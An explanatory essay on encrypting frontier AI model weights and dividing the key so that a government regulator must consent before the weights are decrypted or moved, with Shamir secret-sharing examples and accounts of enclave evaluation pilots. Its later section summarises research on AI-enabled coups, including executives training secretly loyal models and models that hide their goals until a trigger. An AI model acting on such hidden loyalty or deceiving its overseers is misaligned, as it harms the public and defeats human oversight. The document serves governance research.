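# Government regulators holding key shares to frontier AI model weights

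## Model weights, encryption and divided keys

The weights of an AI model are the learned numbers that make it up, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. A company can encrypt the weights and divide the decryption key into pieces, called key shares, so that several holders must act together to read the weights. Researchers in AI governance have suggested that a government body could be one of the holders. Their proposals concern frontier models, which match or exceed the most capable models of their time, and the companies that build them, usually called labs.

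A government key share could check the power of a lab's leaders, who could no longer run or move their strongest models alone. It could also give the officials who hold it control of those models.

### Why a copy is as good as the original

A lab trains a model by passing vast amounts of text and other data through it and gradually adjusting its numbers, called weights, to improve its outputs. The largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models. Together, the weights form a single computer file, terabytes in size. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, treats obtaining that file as equivalent to having trained the model.

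*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American policy research organisation RAND, sets out the reasoning. Reproducing a model from scratch requires the training data, the algorithms and the computing power, and training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs far less. RAND estimated that running the model cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (the fragments of words that a language model processes), so the thief could generate more than 15 trillion tokens for what GPT-4 cost to train. The thief would also need the model's architecture, the layout of its calculations, but might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights. These prices are now out of date, but the argument depends only on the gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it.

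RAND also had a practical reason for concentrating on weights. An engineer can memorise a model's architecture but not several terabytes of weights, and a file that large is hard to send out unnoticed.

If a copy of the weights leaks, the lab has no way to recall it. RAND counted one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Publishing the weights has the same effect, and RAND saw no point in guarding particular copies of a published model. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on who controls frontier AI, adds that when weights are public, there is no company for a supervisor to work inside. A government key share can therefore matter only for models whose developers keep the weights closed.

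### Encrypted in storage, readable in use

Encryption turns a file into data that looks random and can only be turned back with the right key, which is itself a number. RAND sorts security measures into five levels by the strength of the attacker they should stop. Even the lowest level, meant to stop amateurs, includes encrypting stored weights with a key of at least 128 bits. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible 128-bit keys, far too many to try one by one, but each is only sixteen bytes long. Encryption therefore makes it possible to protect several terabytes of weights by protecting one short key.

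RAND's higher security levels add rules about who can use the key. At the second level, the lab keeps all its keys in a key management system, a dedicated service that stores them and controls their use. At the third, more than one person must authorise sensitive access to the weights. These are internal rules, which the lab can change. Giving a key share to an outsider would extend joint authorisation beyond the lab's employees.

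Ordinary encryption does not protect the weights while a model is running, because the computer needs their actual values to multiply the user's input by them, layer after layer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore treat full decryption as a requirement for running a model. Cryptographers can calculate on data that stays encrypted (homomorphic encryption) or that several parties hold in fragments (secure multi-party computation). But *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) reported that even the best of these methods slowed AI models about a hundredfold, so a one-second reply would take more than a minute and a half.

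The more practical route is to decrypt the weights only inside special hardware. A trusted execution environment, or secure enclave, is a sealed-off part of a computer whose memory no other program can read, not even the operating system. The hardware also issues a signed record of the code running inside, which an outsider can check before trusting the machine. A key management system can then release the decryption key only to an enclave whose record matches the approved code. The enclave decrypts data only when a computation requires it, as RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes. The big cloud providers sell versions of this, and Nvidia's H100 chip, widely used for AI, supports it.

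The holders of a divided key can combine their shares inside an enclave. They inspect its code and send in their shares, and the weights become readable only there. Reuel and colleagues regarded shared control of a model through such hardware as still hypothetical and asked for proof-of-concept demonstrations.

Encryption and divided keys fail if the lab has kept a readable copy of the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that insecure backups may defeat the protection. They suggest that the owner of a model with dangerous capabilities may wish to isolate its weights from the start of training, so that even the owner cannot reach them directly. A government key share would need the same isolation to bind the lab. If the weights had ever been stored unencrypted on the lab's own disks, officials would have to rely on the lab's word, or on an audit, that it had deleted every copy.

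### How to divide a key

A group could divide the weights themselves, giving each party some of the model's numbers. Researchers have tried this, but it raises the question of how much computing one party would need to reconstruct the missing part from its own. Dividing the key avoids this question, because a properly made share is useless by itself.

The standard method for dividing a key comes from *How to Share a Secret* (1979) by Adi Shamir, a cryptographer then at MIT. A key stored in one place can be lost in a single accident, but storing copies in several places gives thieves more chances to steal it. To avoid both problems, Shamir split the key into n pieces so that any k of them can rebuild it, while any k − 1 give no information about it. Later writers often use t instead of k and call this a t-of-n threshold.

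The two-of-three case needs only a straight line, and small numbers are enough to show it. Let the secret be 7. Choose a slope at random, say 4, and write the line f(x) = 7 + 4x. All the arithmetic is modulo 17, which means that after each step one keeps only the remainder on division by 17. The three holders receive the line's values at x = 1, 2 and 3:

- f(1) = 7 + 4 = 11
- f(2) = 7 + 8 = 15
- f(3) = 7 + 12 = 19, which leaves 2

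The secret is the value at x = 0, and nobody receives that.

Suppose the first and third holders combine their shares. They know the line passes through 11 at x = 1 and 2 at x = 3. Over two steps the value changes by 2 − 11 = −9, which equals 8 modulo 17. Doubling the slope gives 8, so the slope is 4. The secret is the value at x = 0, one step back from x = 1, so they can calculate it as 11 − 4 = 7 without the second holder's share.

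The first holder, who has only the share 11, knows that the secret plus the slope leaves a remainder of 11 when divided by 17. If the secret were 7, the slope would be 4. If it were 16, the slope would be 12, since 16 + 12 = 28, which leaves 11. Each of the seventeen possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and every slope was equally likely at the start, so the holder knows no more about the secret than before receiving the share. This depends on using remainders. With ordinary whole numbers and no negative slopes, a share of 11 would rule out every secret above 11.

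For a higher threshold k, the line becomes a curve, a random polynomial of degree k − 1 with the secret as its constant term. Any k points determine the curve, but k − 1 points leave every value of the secret equally possible. Real schemes use a prime larger than the key instead of 17. Each share is then about as long as the key, or about 16 bytes for a 128-bit key.

The method requires trust at two points. Whoever creates the shares knows the secret, and whoever combines enough of them to rebuild it also learns it. Shamir's example was a machine for signing company cheques that accepts the magnetic cards of any three executives, rebuilds the signing key temporarily and then destroys it. An enclave could do the same with the key to model weights, and later threshold methods let holders generate and use a key jointly without assembling it in one place.

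Shamir thought such schemes ideal for "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests" who have to cooperate, but he cautioned that giving every member a veto can paralyse the group. Whether a government's share amounts to a veto depends on how the designers divide the key. In the two-of-three example, the government has no veto because the other two holders can proceed without it. Dividing the key this way differs from key escrow, in which a third party holds the whole key, or all its parts, and can decrypt without the owner.

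### Three operations a share can govern

A key share can give its holder any of several powers, because a lab uses its weights in more than one way and can set a separate rule for each use.

The most basic operation is decrypting the weights, with the holders' consent, so that a particular machine can load and run the model. Once the weights are in that machine's memory, withholding a share has no effect until the machine restarts or its permission expires, so a holder who consents once, without an end date, has given up most of their power. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a paper on how governments could pause AI development, describes licences that allow a chip a fixed amount of computation, after which its operator has to apply for another. Permission to decrypt could expire in a similar way.

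Anyone with access can copy the encrypted weights to another site, but the copy is useless without the key. Consent is needed to give the key to a new machine there, or to release the weights unencrypted. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a similar control called "model locking". Chips would encrypt the weights during training, and the lab could train and test its model in a secured environment. To deploy or transfer the model, the lab would need a decryption key from an oversight body, which might be a national regulator. In more advanced versions, several parties would have to decrypt jointly. The proposal would hinder theft and hasty release. The paper acknowledges that a lab could still misuse the model internally, and an official whose key share covers only movement has no say over what the lab does with the model on its own premises.

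Approving a change of holders is the operation that is easiest to overlook. Shamir pointed out that one can replace all the shares without changing the secret, by drawing a new line through the same point. If the new line is 7 + 9x, the shares become 16, 8 and 0. Combining an old share with a new one then gives the wrong secret. For example, the old 11 and the new 0 would give 8 instead of 7. Replacing the shares is useful when an official leaves office or a thief obtains one share, but whoever controls the reissue can also leave someone out. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that a secure system still leaves open who has the authority to modify it. If a lab could reissue shares by itself, it could drop the regulator after a disagreement, and a government with the same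 power could drop the lab. Old shares also still work with one another, so two dismissed holders in the example could rebuild 7 together. To shut them out for good, the lab would have to encrypt the weights again under a new key and destroy the files that the old key opens.

A proposal that gives a regulator "a share" therefore says little until it names the operations that the share covers.

### Which public bodies, and what exists now

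Three kinds of public body could plausibly hold a share. A civilian regulator licenses or supervises companies, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does with American reactors. A standards institute, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the US Commerce Department, writes technical standards and tests products against them, but usually has no power to punish anyone. A security agency, such as the National Security Agency, has the most experience guarding keys, but also has its own interest in what a powerful model can do. The choice matters because supervising a flow of information creates another well-informed party that could misuse it, which Bluemke and colleagues call the recursive oversight problem.

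As of October 2026, no law, bill or published lab policy is known to give any of these bodies a share in the key to a frontier model's weights. The evidence for this is indirect, and a private contract or classified arrangement would not appear in the public record. The technical literature does contain proposals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI rules through chips, covers a scheme under which training runs would need approval from all, or a majority, of a set of governments. It reports that no prototype exists and that nobody has settled how to manage the keys or what should happen when one government fails to respond. The scheme concerns permission to train a model, not custody of the finished weights.

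The closest thing to a working example is a trial that the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) ran with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that builds privacy software. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes how OpenMined placed one of Anthropic's models and the institute's confidential biology questions in the same secure enclave. The evaluation itself took under two hours, and neither side saw the other's material. The trial showed that a government body and a lab can jointly enforce the terms of a test, but the institute had no part in the custody of the weights, which stayed private to Anthropic throughout.

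## What a government share can block and what it can release

A regulator with a key share may have a veto over a model, almost no influence over it, or the means to decrypt it against the lab's wishes. The regulator's power depends on how many shares exist, how many are needed to decrypt the weights, and who holds the rest.

### Two tests

Suppose a key has n shares and any t of them can decrypt the weights. A holder with w shares can release the weights, meaning decrypt them without anyone's help, if w ≥ t. The holder can block decryption, even if everyone else agrees to it, if the other n − w shares number fewer than t.

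In a 2-of-3 scheme, the lab, the regulator and a custodian each hold one share of the key, and any two shares can unlock the weights. The regulator cannot release the weights alone, and it cannot block a release that the lab and the custodian both support. Its share matters only when those two disagree, and then its choice decides the outcome.

The tests also work for groups, whose members add their shares together. A group can release exactly when the people outside it cannot block. So if the lab cannot block on its own, everyone else together has enough shares to decrypt its model without it. A lab that wants to prevent this needs a veto, and so does a government that wants to stop the lab from going ahead without it. Both can have a veto, but then either can block any decryption.

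Low thresholds weaken everyone's veto. If the threshold t is no more than half of the n shares, two separate groups can each decrypt the weights without the other. With a 2-of-4 key, for example, the lab and its custodian could release the weights without the consent of the two government agencies holding the other shares, and the agencies could do the same without the lab or the custodian.

### Four arrangements

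The table applies the tests to four ways of including the government. In the last one, the regulator's share is required, and the three private holders are the lab, a custodian and an auditor.

| Arrangement | Who can block alone | Who can release without the lab | Who can release without the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-2: lab and regulator | The lab; the regulator | No one | No one |
| 2-of-3: lab, regulator and outside custodian | No one | Regulator and custodian together | Lab and custodian together |
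| 3-of-5: lab with two shares, three agencies with one each | No single holder | The three agencies together | No one |
| Required regulator share, plus 2-of-3 among private holders | The regulator | Regulator, custodian and auditor together | No one |

A 2-of-2 key is the simplest way to give both sides a veto, but losing either share has the same effect as a permanent refusal. If the regulator's only copy is destroyed, the lab can no longer decrypt its own model. Backup copies would reduce this risk but make theft more likely.

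Adding a custodian, perhaps a bank or a specialist escrow company, solves that problem, because any two of the three holders can act without the third. But it also removes the lab's and the regulator's vetoes, so the custodian decides most disputes between them, and the regulator's power depends on how independent the custodian is.

In the 3-of-5 key, the lab holds two shares and three agencies hold one each. The lab needs the help of only one agency to decrypt the model, and it can choose the most accommodating, so the agencies can block it only if all three refuse. The three agencies can also decrypt the model together without the lab's consent. If the threshold were four, they could not do so, and the lab would need the consent of two agencies instead of one.

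The fourth arrangement gives the regulator a veto without letting the government decrypt by itself. Suppose the secret is 7, with all arithmetic modulo 17. The dealer, who creates the shares, picks a random number for the regulator, say 3, which leaves 4 because 3 + 4 = 7. The dealer then divides the 4 among the three private holders by Shamir's straight-line method. With the line 4 + 5x, the lab gets 9, the custodian 14 and the auditor 2. Any two of them can recover the 4, but without the regulator's 3, even all three together learn nothing about the secret, since the regulator's number could be any of the seventeen possibilities. The regulator also learns nothing about the secret from its own share, which is just a random number.

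Other government agencies hold no shares, so they could not help the regulator decrypt the weights. The regulator would need two private holders, which could be the custodian and the auditor, so the lab does not have a veto. Giving the lab two of the three private shares would give it one, but the custodian and the auditor would then have no role. Decryption would require the lab and the regulator and nobody else, which is a 2-of-2 key again.

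### Holders with the same superior count as one

The tests assume that each holder decides independently. Anyone who can order several holders to use their shares effectively has all of those shares.

In the 3-of-5 arrangement, a superior who could command all three agencies would control enough shares to release the weights without the lab and to block the lab from using them, even though each agency holds only one share and appears to have little power. Splitting the shares among agencies would limit that superior only in that someone at each agency might refuse or delay. Whether American agencies would have to obey such an order is a legal question that a designer has to answer before working out who controls how many shares.

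The same applies to private holders. A custodian that depends on the lab for most of its income may do what the lab wants, which in the 2-of-3 arrangement would give the lab two shares and full control of the key. A custodian that needs a government licence to stay in business might side with the regulator instead, which would give the government full control.

### What division does to the risk of theft

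Dividing the key also makes the weights harder to steal. Suppose, for illustration, that each year a thief has a 10% chance of breaking into the lab and taking whatever key or share it has, and a 5% chance of doing the same to each of the regulator and the custodian. Suppose also that the break-ins are independent, so that success against one holder doesn't change the chance of success against another.

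If the lab has the whole key, the yearly risk is 10%. Under a 2-of-2 key, the thief has to rob both the lab and the regulator, and the risk falls to 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5%. Under a 2-of-3 key, any two holders will do:

- lab and regulator only: 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.475%
- lab and custodian only: 0.10 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.475%
- regulator and custodian only: 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.225%
- all three: 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.025%

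These add up to 1.2%. The spare share that protects against accidents makes theft more than twice as likely as under the 2-of-2 key, though far less likely than when the lab holds the key alone. This sum applies when the thief already has a copy of the encrypted weights. If the only copies are at the lab, a thief who robs just the regulator and the custodian has no weights to decrypt, and the risk is slightly under 1%.

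This calculation depends heavily on whether the agencies' risks are independent. Under the 3-of-5 key, if each of the three agencies has a separate 5% risk, the yearly chance of theft is about 1.4%. If they instead keep their shares on one government network with a 5% risk, a single break-in yields all three shares, and the chance of theft is 5%.

A flaw in equipment that every holder uses would be worse still. Suppose there is a 3% chance each year that someone finds a way into the type of secure hardware where the holders combine their shares. The risk under the 2-of-2 key then rises from 0.5% to about 3.5%. Adding more holders would barely reduce it, because the thief no longer has to steal any holder's share.

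Such flaws do occur. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists several attacks on Intel's SGX enclaves, including Foreshadow, Plundervolt and SGAxe, as evidence that enclaves are hard to secure in practice. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) explain in *Double Blind Evals* that an enclave's security rests on secret numbers the manufacturer burns into each chip and on certificates it publishes so that outsiders can recognise a genuine one. If those secrets leak, or the manufacturer mishandles the keys behind its certificates, outsiders can no longer trust the chip's signed record of what it is running. A cloud provider and a chipmaker could also defeat the protection by working together, so a government that held a share would have to ask whether the lab or another government could pressure both companies.

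### Technical ways to share control

Dividing a key adds the least overhead of any way to share control, since holders have to act only when someone wants to load or move the weights, and the model then runs at normal speed. The arrangement is weakest when the holders combine their shares. With threshold decryption, each holder uses its own share to produce a partial result, and only the partial results are combined. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling (2026)* contains a small working example that combines this method with computing on encrypted data. Three sites generated a key jointly, and reading any total required a partial decryption from every site. They fit a Cox regression, a standard statistical model of survival times, and every coefficient matched the unencrypted result to within about two parts in a trillion. A Cox regression has only a handful of coefficients,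 so for a frontier model the holders would more plausibly use threshold decryption to give a short decryption key to an enclave.

Control over the movement of weights is easier to enforce if the lab's buildings and networks leave few ways out. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security (2026)*, written for the highest of the five security levels, would keep the weights in isolated networks, each confined to one facility and not directly linked to the others. It would cap how much data can leave and require larger transfers to travel under guard on encrypted physical media. If a lab followed this standard, moving the weights would mean sending someone with an encrypted drive, and officials holding a required share could decide whether the drive was readable at the other end.

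A key share controls whether the weights can be decrypted or moved, not what staff do with a model that is already running. Several other techniques would give the regulator some control over running the model.

#### Computing on encrypted weights

If a computer could run a model without decrypting it, no readable copy of the weights would ever exist, and the key holders could control the model's output. Homomorphic encryption and secure multi-party computation make this possible in principle, but they are much slower than ordinary computation. *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) reports a slowdown of more than a thousandfold for homomorphic encryption and at least 24-fold for multi-party computation, which also requires the parties to exchange more than 16 bytes for every multiplication of two 16-bit numbers. The paper concludes that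 neither method could be used to train large neural networks.

The methods have since improved, but they are still far from practical for frontier models. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) ran Llama3-8B, a model with eight billion weights, under homomorphic encryption on several graphics processors. It took 43 seconds to produce the first token of an answer. The calculation would have needed 112 terabytes of memory if the team had not compressed the data more than a hundredfold. Cerium also encrypts only the user's question, to protect it from the lab, and leaves the weights readable on the server. A government share needs encryption that hides the weights from the lab.

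*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model with seven billion weights took about five minutes per token under multi-party computation, and that most experiments use much smaller models. It also finds that a customer cannot adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against an AI provider without the provider's cooperation. A regulator would be in a similar position unless the law required the lab to cooperate.

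#### Splitting the model

Martic and colleagues proposed an alternative that needs less computation, dividing the model itself. One party holds the first layer and another holds the rest. To train the model, the party with the first layer runs the data through it and sends the intermediate results to the other, which finishes the calculation, measures the error and sends corrections back. Neither can run the model alone, and no encryption slows the process.

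The protection depends on how hard the missing part is to replace. To measure this, the team divided the cost of retraining a model after removing part of it by the original cost of reaching the same performance. A result of 1 would mean a thief with the remaining layers was no better off than someone starting from scratch, and a result near 0 would mean the split protected almost nothing.

Researchers wiped individual layers from two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet50, and from several programs that had learned to play video games, then retrained them. The number of missing weights affected the difficulty of restoring a model much less than their type and position did. The game-playing programs were harder to complete than the image classifiers, partly because an attacker would lack the record of games the original had learned from. The researchers tried only a few retraining methods,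 so their figures are upper limits on the retraining an attacker would need, and they thought much faster methods probably existed.

Giving a regulator one layer of a model's weights is a poor defence against the lab that trained it. The team assumed an attacker with all the training data and everything except the missing weights, which fairly describes such a lab. The regulator would also have to run computers that helped answer every query. But unlike the holder of a key share, it could stop the model at any moment by switching those computers off.

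*Unextractable Protocol Models (2026)* adapts the idea for strangers who train a model together over a network. Each participant handles only part of the model, and the weights keep changing so that parts collected at different times do not fit together, although the whole model always works normally. The purpose is commercial, since participants can charge for access only if nobody can obtain a complete copy. The design assumes that most participants are honest, so it offers little assurance when the only participants are a lab and a government that distrust each other.

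#### Hardware that requires several approvals

Of these methods, only secure enclaves currently work for large models at close to normal speed. *Confidential LLM Inference (2025)* compared the available protections, tested enclaves on Llama2 models of up to 70 billion weights, and reached the same conclusion.

An enclave's software can block a job until several parties have signed their approval. It can also enforce conditions that a key share alone cannot, such as allowing one particular program to run only once. A regulator could therefore approve safety tests but not commercial use. But the parties then rely on the chip and its software to apply the rules, whereas the secrecy of a divided key rests on mathematics.

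The hardware for the most demanding version does not exist yet. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than twenty leaders and experts from industry, government and research about what AI security most needs. Designing and building a tamper-resistant hardware module to store and protect weights came eighth in importance, and wider use of enclaves came fourth.

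### The trial by the UK institute, Anthropic and OpenMined

The UK AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined tested approval of this kind on a small scale in a 2024 trial, which Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. The institute and Anthropic each put its material on its own server, along with a made-up version in the same format. A researcher could use the made-up versions to write the test program, then submit it with rules about what it could use and who would receive the results. Staff on both sides reviewed the program, could check the enclave's signed record, and signed their approval. The enclave, which ran on an Nvidia H100 chip in Microsoft's cloud, fetched the model and the questions over encrypted connections only after both sides had approved. It then ran the test, sent the results to the researcher and shut down, erasing whatever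 was left.

Neither side risked a real secret in the trial. GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019 whose weights are public, stood in for Anthropic's own model, and the institute's questions were five rows from a public biology dataset. The trial could show that the procedure worked, but not that either organisation would trust it with something valuable.

The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call, and people spent nearly all of that time reading and approving code. The computers took only 1 minute and 11 seconds to move the material, run the test and return the results. Half an hour is acceptable for an occasional safety test but too long for a service that answers users all day, so a regulator would have to approve general rules for such a service instead of individual jobs.

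This was a 2-of-2 arrangement for a single computation, so either side could block the joint test and neither could run it alone. But the institute's veto applied only to that test. Anthropic kept its models on its own systems and could have run the same program there if the institute had refused.

The trial also used a single chip, while the largest models need many working together. Trask and colleagues warned that larger groups of enclaves could leak information through the timing of messages between chips, and called for more research. The researcher could also see the model's architecture, which a lab would normally want to hide. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing (2026)* still judged that such methods needed to become significantly more efficient before they would be viable for frontier models.

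Google DeepMind announced a more serious test in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes an evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary model and one of the smaller ones in the Gemini family, in which the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the questions. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested the model with unpublished questions from the benchmarking group MLCommons, and Singapore's AI safety institute tested it separately with its own questions. In *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, OpenMined acknowledged that the 2024 trial had not reached the main goal of protecting two organisations' actual secrets, and presented the new one as the first to do so.

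The pilot again required both parties to approve the code before it ran. The only extra privilege of the party that launches the enclave is that it can switch it off, which gives it another way to block but no other way to release. A government that wants only a veto over a particular use of a model might find this useful if it hosts the enclave.

The pilot still required some trust in Google. Removing all of Google's proprietary code from the model's software would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI agreed to proceed without being able to inspect everything that ran. Google's own services signed and checked the enclave's record of its software, and outsiders could not fully reproduce that software to verify it. Trask, Messing and colleagues list these as problems for future work. The problems are more serious for a regulator with a key share than for an evaluator, who may lose some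 test questions by trusting a wrong record. A regulator that makes the same mistake may contribute its share to a machine that lets the lab keep a readable copy of the weights, which would make its veto worthless.

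## The case for a government share as a check on lab leaders

The technical problems with a government share would be worth solving if a lab's own leaders were a danger. Executives set the rules that protect the weights, so they can change those rules or exempt themselves. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, accepts that insiders can ultimately get around some traditional security measures, and suggests running models in secure enclaves. That protects the weights from employees who lack the key, but the executives still decide who gets it. If nobody could decrypt the weights without a regulator's share, the regulator could refuse the executives too.

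### How a few people could take power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe the danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They had in mind systems far more capable than those that existed when they wrote in April 2025, and better than the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers.

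Their argument starts from the premise that anyone seizing power has always needed other people's help. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse an order, strike or warn others. Military coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be too. AI systems that could do all these people's jobs would remove that check if they obeyed one person.

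Very few people might control frontier AI systems. Forethought cited an estimate that the largest training run would cost more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027, which few organisations could afford. Once AI systems can do AI research, the leading lab could use its best model to build a better one and pull far ahead of its rivals.

Access could narrow inside the lab as well. In 2025 many employees could use versions of a model with few safeguards months before the public received a restricted version. As models become more dangerous, labs will probably limit what their staff can use. A chief executive could demand an exemption, perhaps claiming that monitoring slowed the work or created legal risks. If AI systems replaced human researchers, the lab would no longer need to give researchers access. A few executives could then direct an enormous AI workforce, and outsiders might not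 know how capable it was.

Those executives could also make the systems secretly loyal to them. An executive would tell the lab's current AI systems to train the next generation to serve him while appearing to serve everyone. Each generation would train the next in the same way, until the lab sold a secretly loyal system to the army. Auditors might not detect the loyalty if their own AI tools were weaker than the lab's, or if the lab withheld its training data.

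An executive might not need to sell the army anything. He could use his exclusive access to hack its automated weapons, or have robots build drones in secret. Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough for past coups when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

The evidence for this argument is mostly projection. Researchers have trained models that hide their true goals until a chosen moment, but Forethought called this deception basic and easy to discover, and thought it would be very hard to slip a secret loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed in 2025. The argument depends on that becoming easier as AI systems take over the work of building AI. The danger is smaller, though still present, if several labs stay level with one another. The argument also applies equally to heads of state, whom a government share might help.

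If the projection is right, the usual remedy of punishing executives after misconduct could fail, because nobody can punish an executive who has taken over the state. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) used similar reasoning in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They argued for building AI rules into chips because preventing a violation matters most when it could leave nobody able to respond. A required government share also works in advance. It might work even if it could be broken, because Forethought expects many potential plotters to be opportunists who would act only if they had an easy chance.

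### Which remedies a share would serve

Forethought's recommendations do not include a key share for a regulator. The closest is a contract between a lab and a government that lets either veto particularly dangerous projects or deployments. Forethought also suggests laws requiring a lab to seek approval for certain dangerous steps, and security measures that hold against the most senior executives. With a contract or a law alone, the lab's leaders could go ahead without asking and hope nobody noticed. If the regulator held a required share, the leaders could not load the weights without asking.

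A share would fit especially well with another of its suggestions, requiring several people's permission before anyone can use a model without safeguards. The regulator could agree to decrypt the weights only inside an enclave whose approved software kept the safeguards on and recorded every use. An executive who wanted a private, unmonitored copy would then need the regulator to approve different software.

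The regulator could also prevent tampering after an audit. Forethought recommends taking a digital fingerprint of a model as soon as training ends. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short number calculated from the whole file, and changing even one weight almost certainly changes it. If the regulator kept a copy of the fingerprint, the enclave could compare it with the model's current one and stop before running the model if they differed. But this comparison would not detect a loyalty that someone had trained into the model before the fingerprint was taken. Finding that would take an audit of the model's internal workings, its training data and the code that produced it. A regulator could demand the audit as a condition of its consent, but its share would not make the audit more reliable.

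Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, is harder to deal with. It changes the weights and so the fingerprint. Lab staff do it constantly, and Forethought warns that any fine-tuning could produce a model that ignores its original rules. A regulator that approved each job would slow ordinary research, while one that gave blanket permission would let an executive make a private version. Forethought suggests requiring more sign-offs for projects that use more computing power. A regulator could also use computing power to decide which jobs need its approval, but small jobs would then escape its review.

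A share would do little for Forethought's remaining remedies, which aim to inform auditors, employees and legislators from all major parties about what the strongest models can do and to let trusted outsiders use them. A veto can keep an executive from using a model, but it does not let anyone else use it. A share in one model's key also does not prevent the lab from training a new model and leaving its weights unencrypted. To prevent that, the regulator would need some control over training.

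### Proposals that give an outside body the key

Petrie and colleagues described hardware that could provide that control. They would seal each AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second processor, which would check everything entering or leaving. If a model had used more than a set amount of computation in training, the processor would block its weights from leaving the chip unless they were encrypted for other chips of the same kind. It could also prevent the lab from moving, deploying or further training a model until another party had signed a confirmation, for example that a regulator had received the model's test results. If anyone broke the seal, the device would erase its secrets and permanently disable the chip.

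The team designed this mainly for agreements between countries, but noted that it could also reduce insider threats. In 2024, they expected the necessary research to take several years.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, the 2025 paper on pausing AI development, credits them with the idea behind its "model locking". It suggests that a national regulator, a treaty organisation, or a group of safety evaluators who would assess the model first could issue the decryption key. The law would require large or risky training runs to use chips with the lock, and auditors would visit training sites to check. Anyone who saw a locked model in public use without approval would know that a lab had broken the rules.

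In its simplest form, this arrangement is closer to key escrow than to a key share, because the regulator alone controls the key and can decrypt any copy of the weights it obtains. The paper's joint-decryption version would avoid this if it also required the lab's share.

Locking governs only release and transfer, so it doesn't constrain the people Forethought worries about most, the lab leaders who could use the model internally to develop its successor. If a regulator blocked a model's release while the lab's leaders continued to use it, the block would even help give them the exclusive access that Forethought fears. To check lab leaders, the regulator would need to have the power to give or refuse time-limited consent for loading the model inside the lab.

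Lab leaders are also well placed to attack the chips that protect the weights, since they control the buildings where the chips are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers weights that only certain chips can decrypt, and concludes that the method would probably not survive physical attacks unless the chips were substantially hardened. Someone who extracted a chip's private key could decrypt the weights elsewhere. However, outsiders would know which machines could run the model, so inspectors would know where to look.

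*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), the successor to the chip proposal, acknowledges that early versions would probably need occasional physical inspections. As in the earlier proposal, the chips would need a government licence for certain work. The licence would have to expire, because the chip's owner controls which messages reach the chip and could block an order to stop.

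Petrie and colleagues also warn that whoever sets the rules for such chips could "very cheaply exert great power" over their use. They suggest guaranteeing a baseline of harmless work, such as small computing jobs or running an approved model, that no authority could forbid. In a key-share scheme, the lab might keep a permanent right to run models that the regulator has cleared. But nobody can reliably correct a mistake in the baseline later, and a model may prove dangerous years after approval.

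Their report also describes a way to begin without a law. A company could bind its own chips to a rule that even the company could not lift for a fixed period, and prove to others that it had done so. Rival labs could make such commitments on condition that the others did the same. Their leaders might agree because none of them yet knows who will be in a position to seize power, which is the reason Forethought gives for supporting protections early.

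### A public holder or a private custodian

An escrow company or a non-profit group of evaluators could also hold the required share. Whether a regulator would do it better depends on how independent it is from the lab, how accountable it is to the public, what it knows and what it can punish.

A custodian hired by the lab can lose its contract for refusing a request. A regulator has a budget and duties set by law, and the lab cannot dismiss it. This protection is incomplete, because the lab can still lobby the politicians who oversee the regulator or offer its officials better-paid jobs. A legislature could also protect a private custodian by giving it a fixed term and funding it through a levy on all labs. A regulator starts with more independence from the lab, but politicians, possibly including the President, can dismiss its leaders or cut its budget.

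Answering to voters is an advantage only when voters can find out what the regulator decided. A government might keep its approvals for the most dangerous models secret. Petrie and colleagues propose that authorities be able to prove which licences they have issued, and a regulator could show such a record to legislators from every major party. Voters could also lose influence over the government. Forethought compares AI with oil, because a state that can fund itself with taxes from AI companies has less need to keep its citizens prosperous. It would also have a strong financial reason to approve whatever its largest taxpayer wanted.

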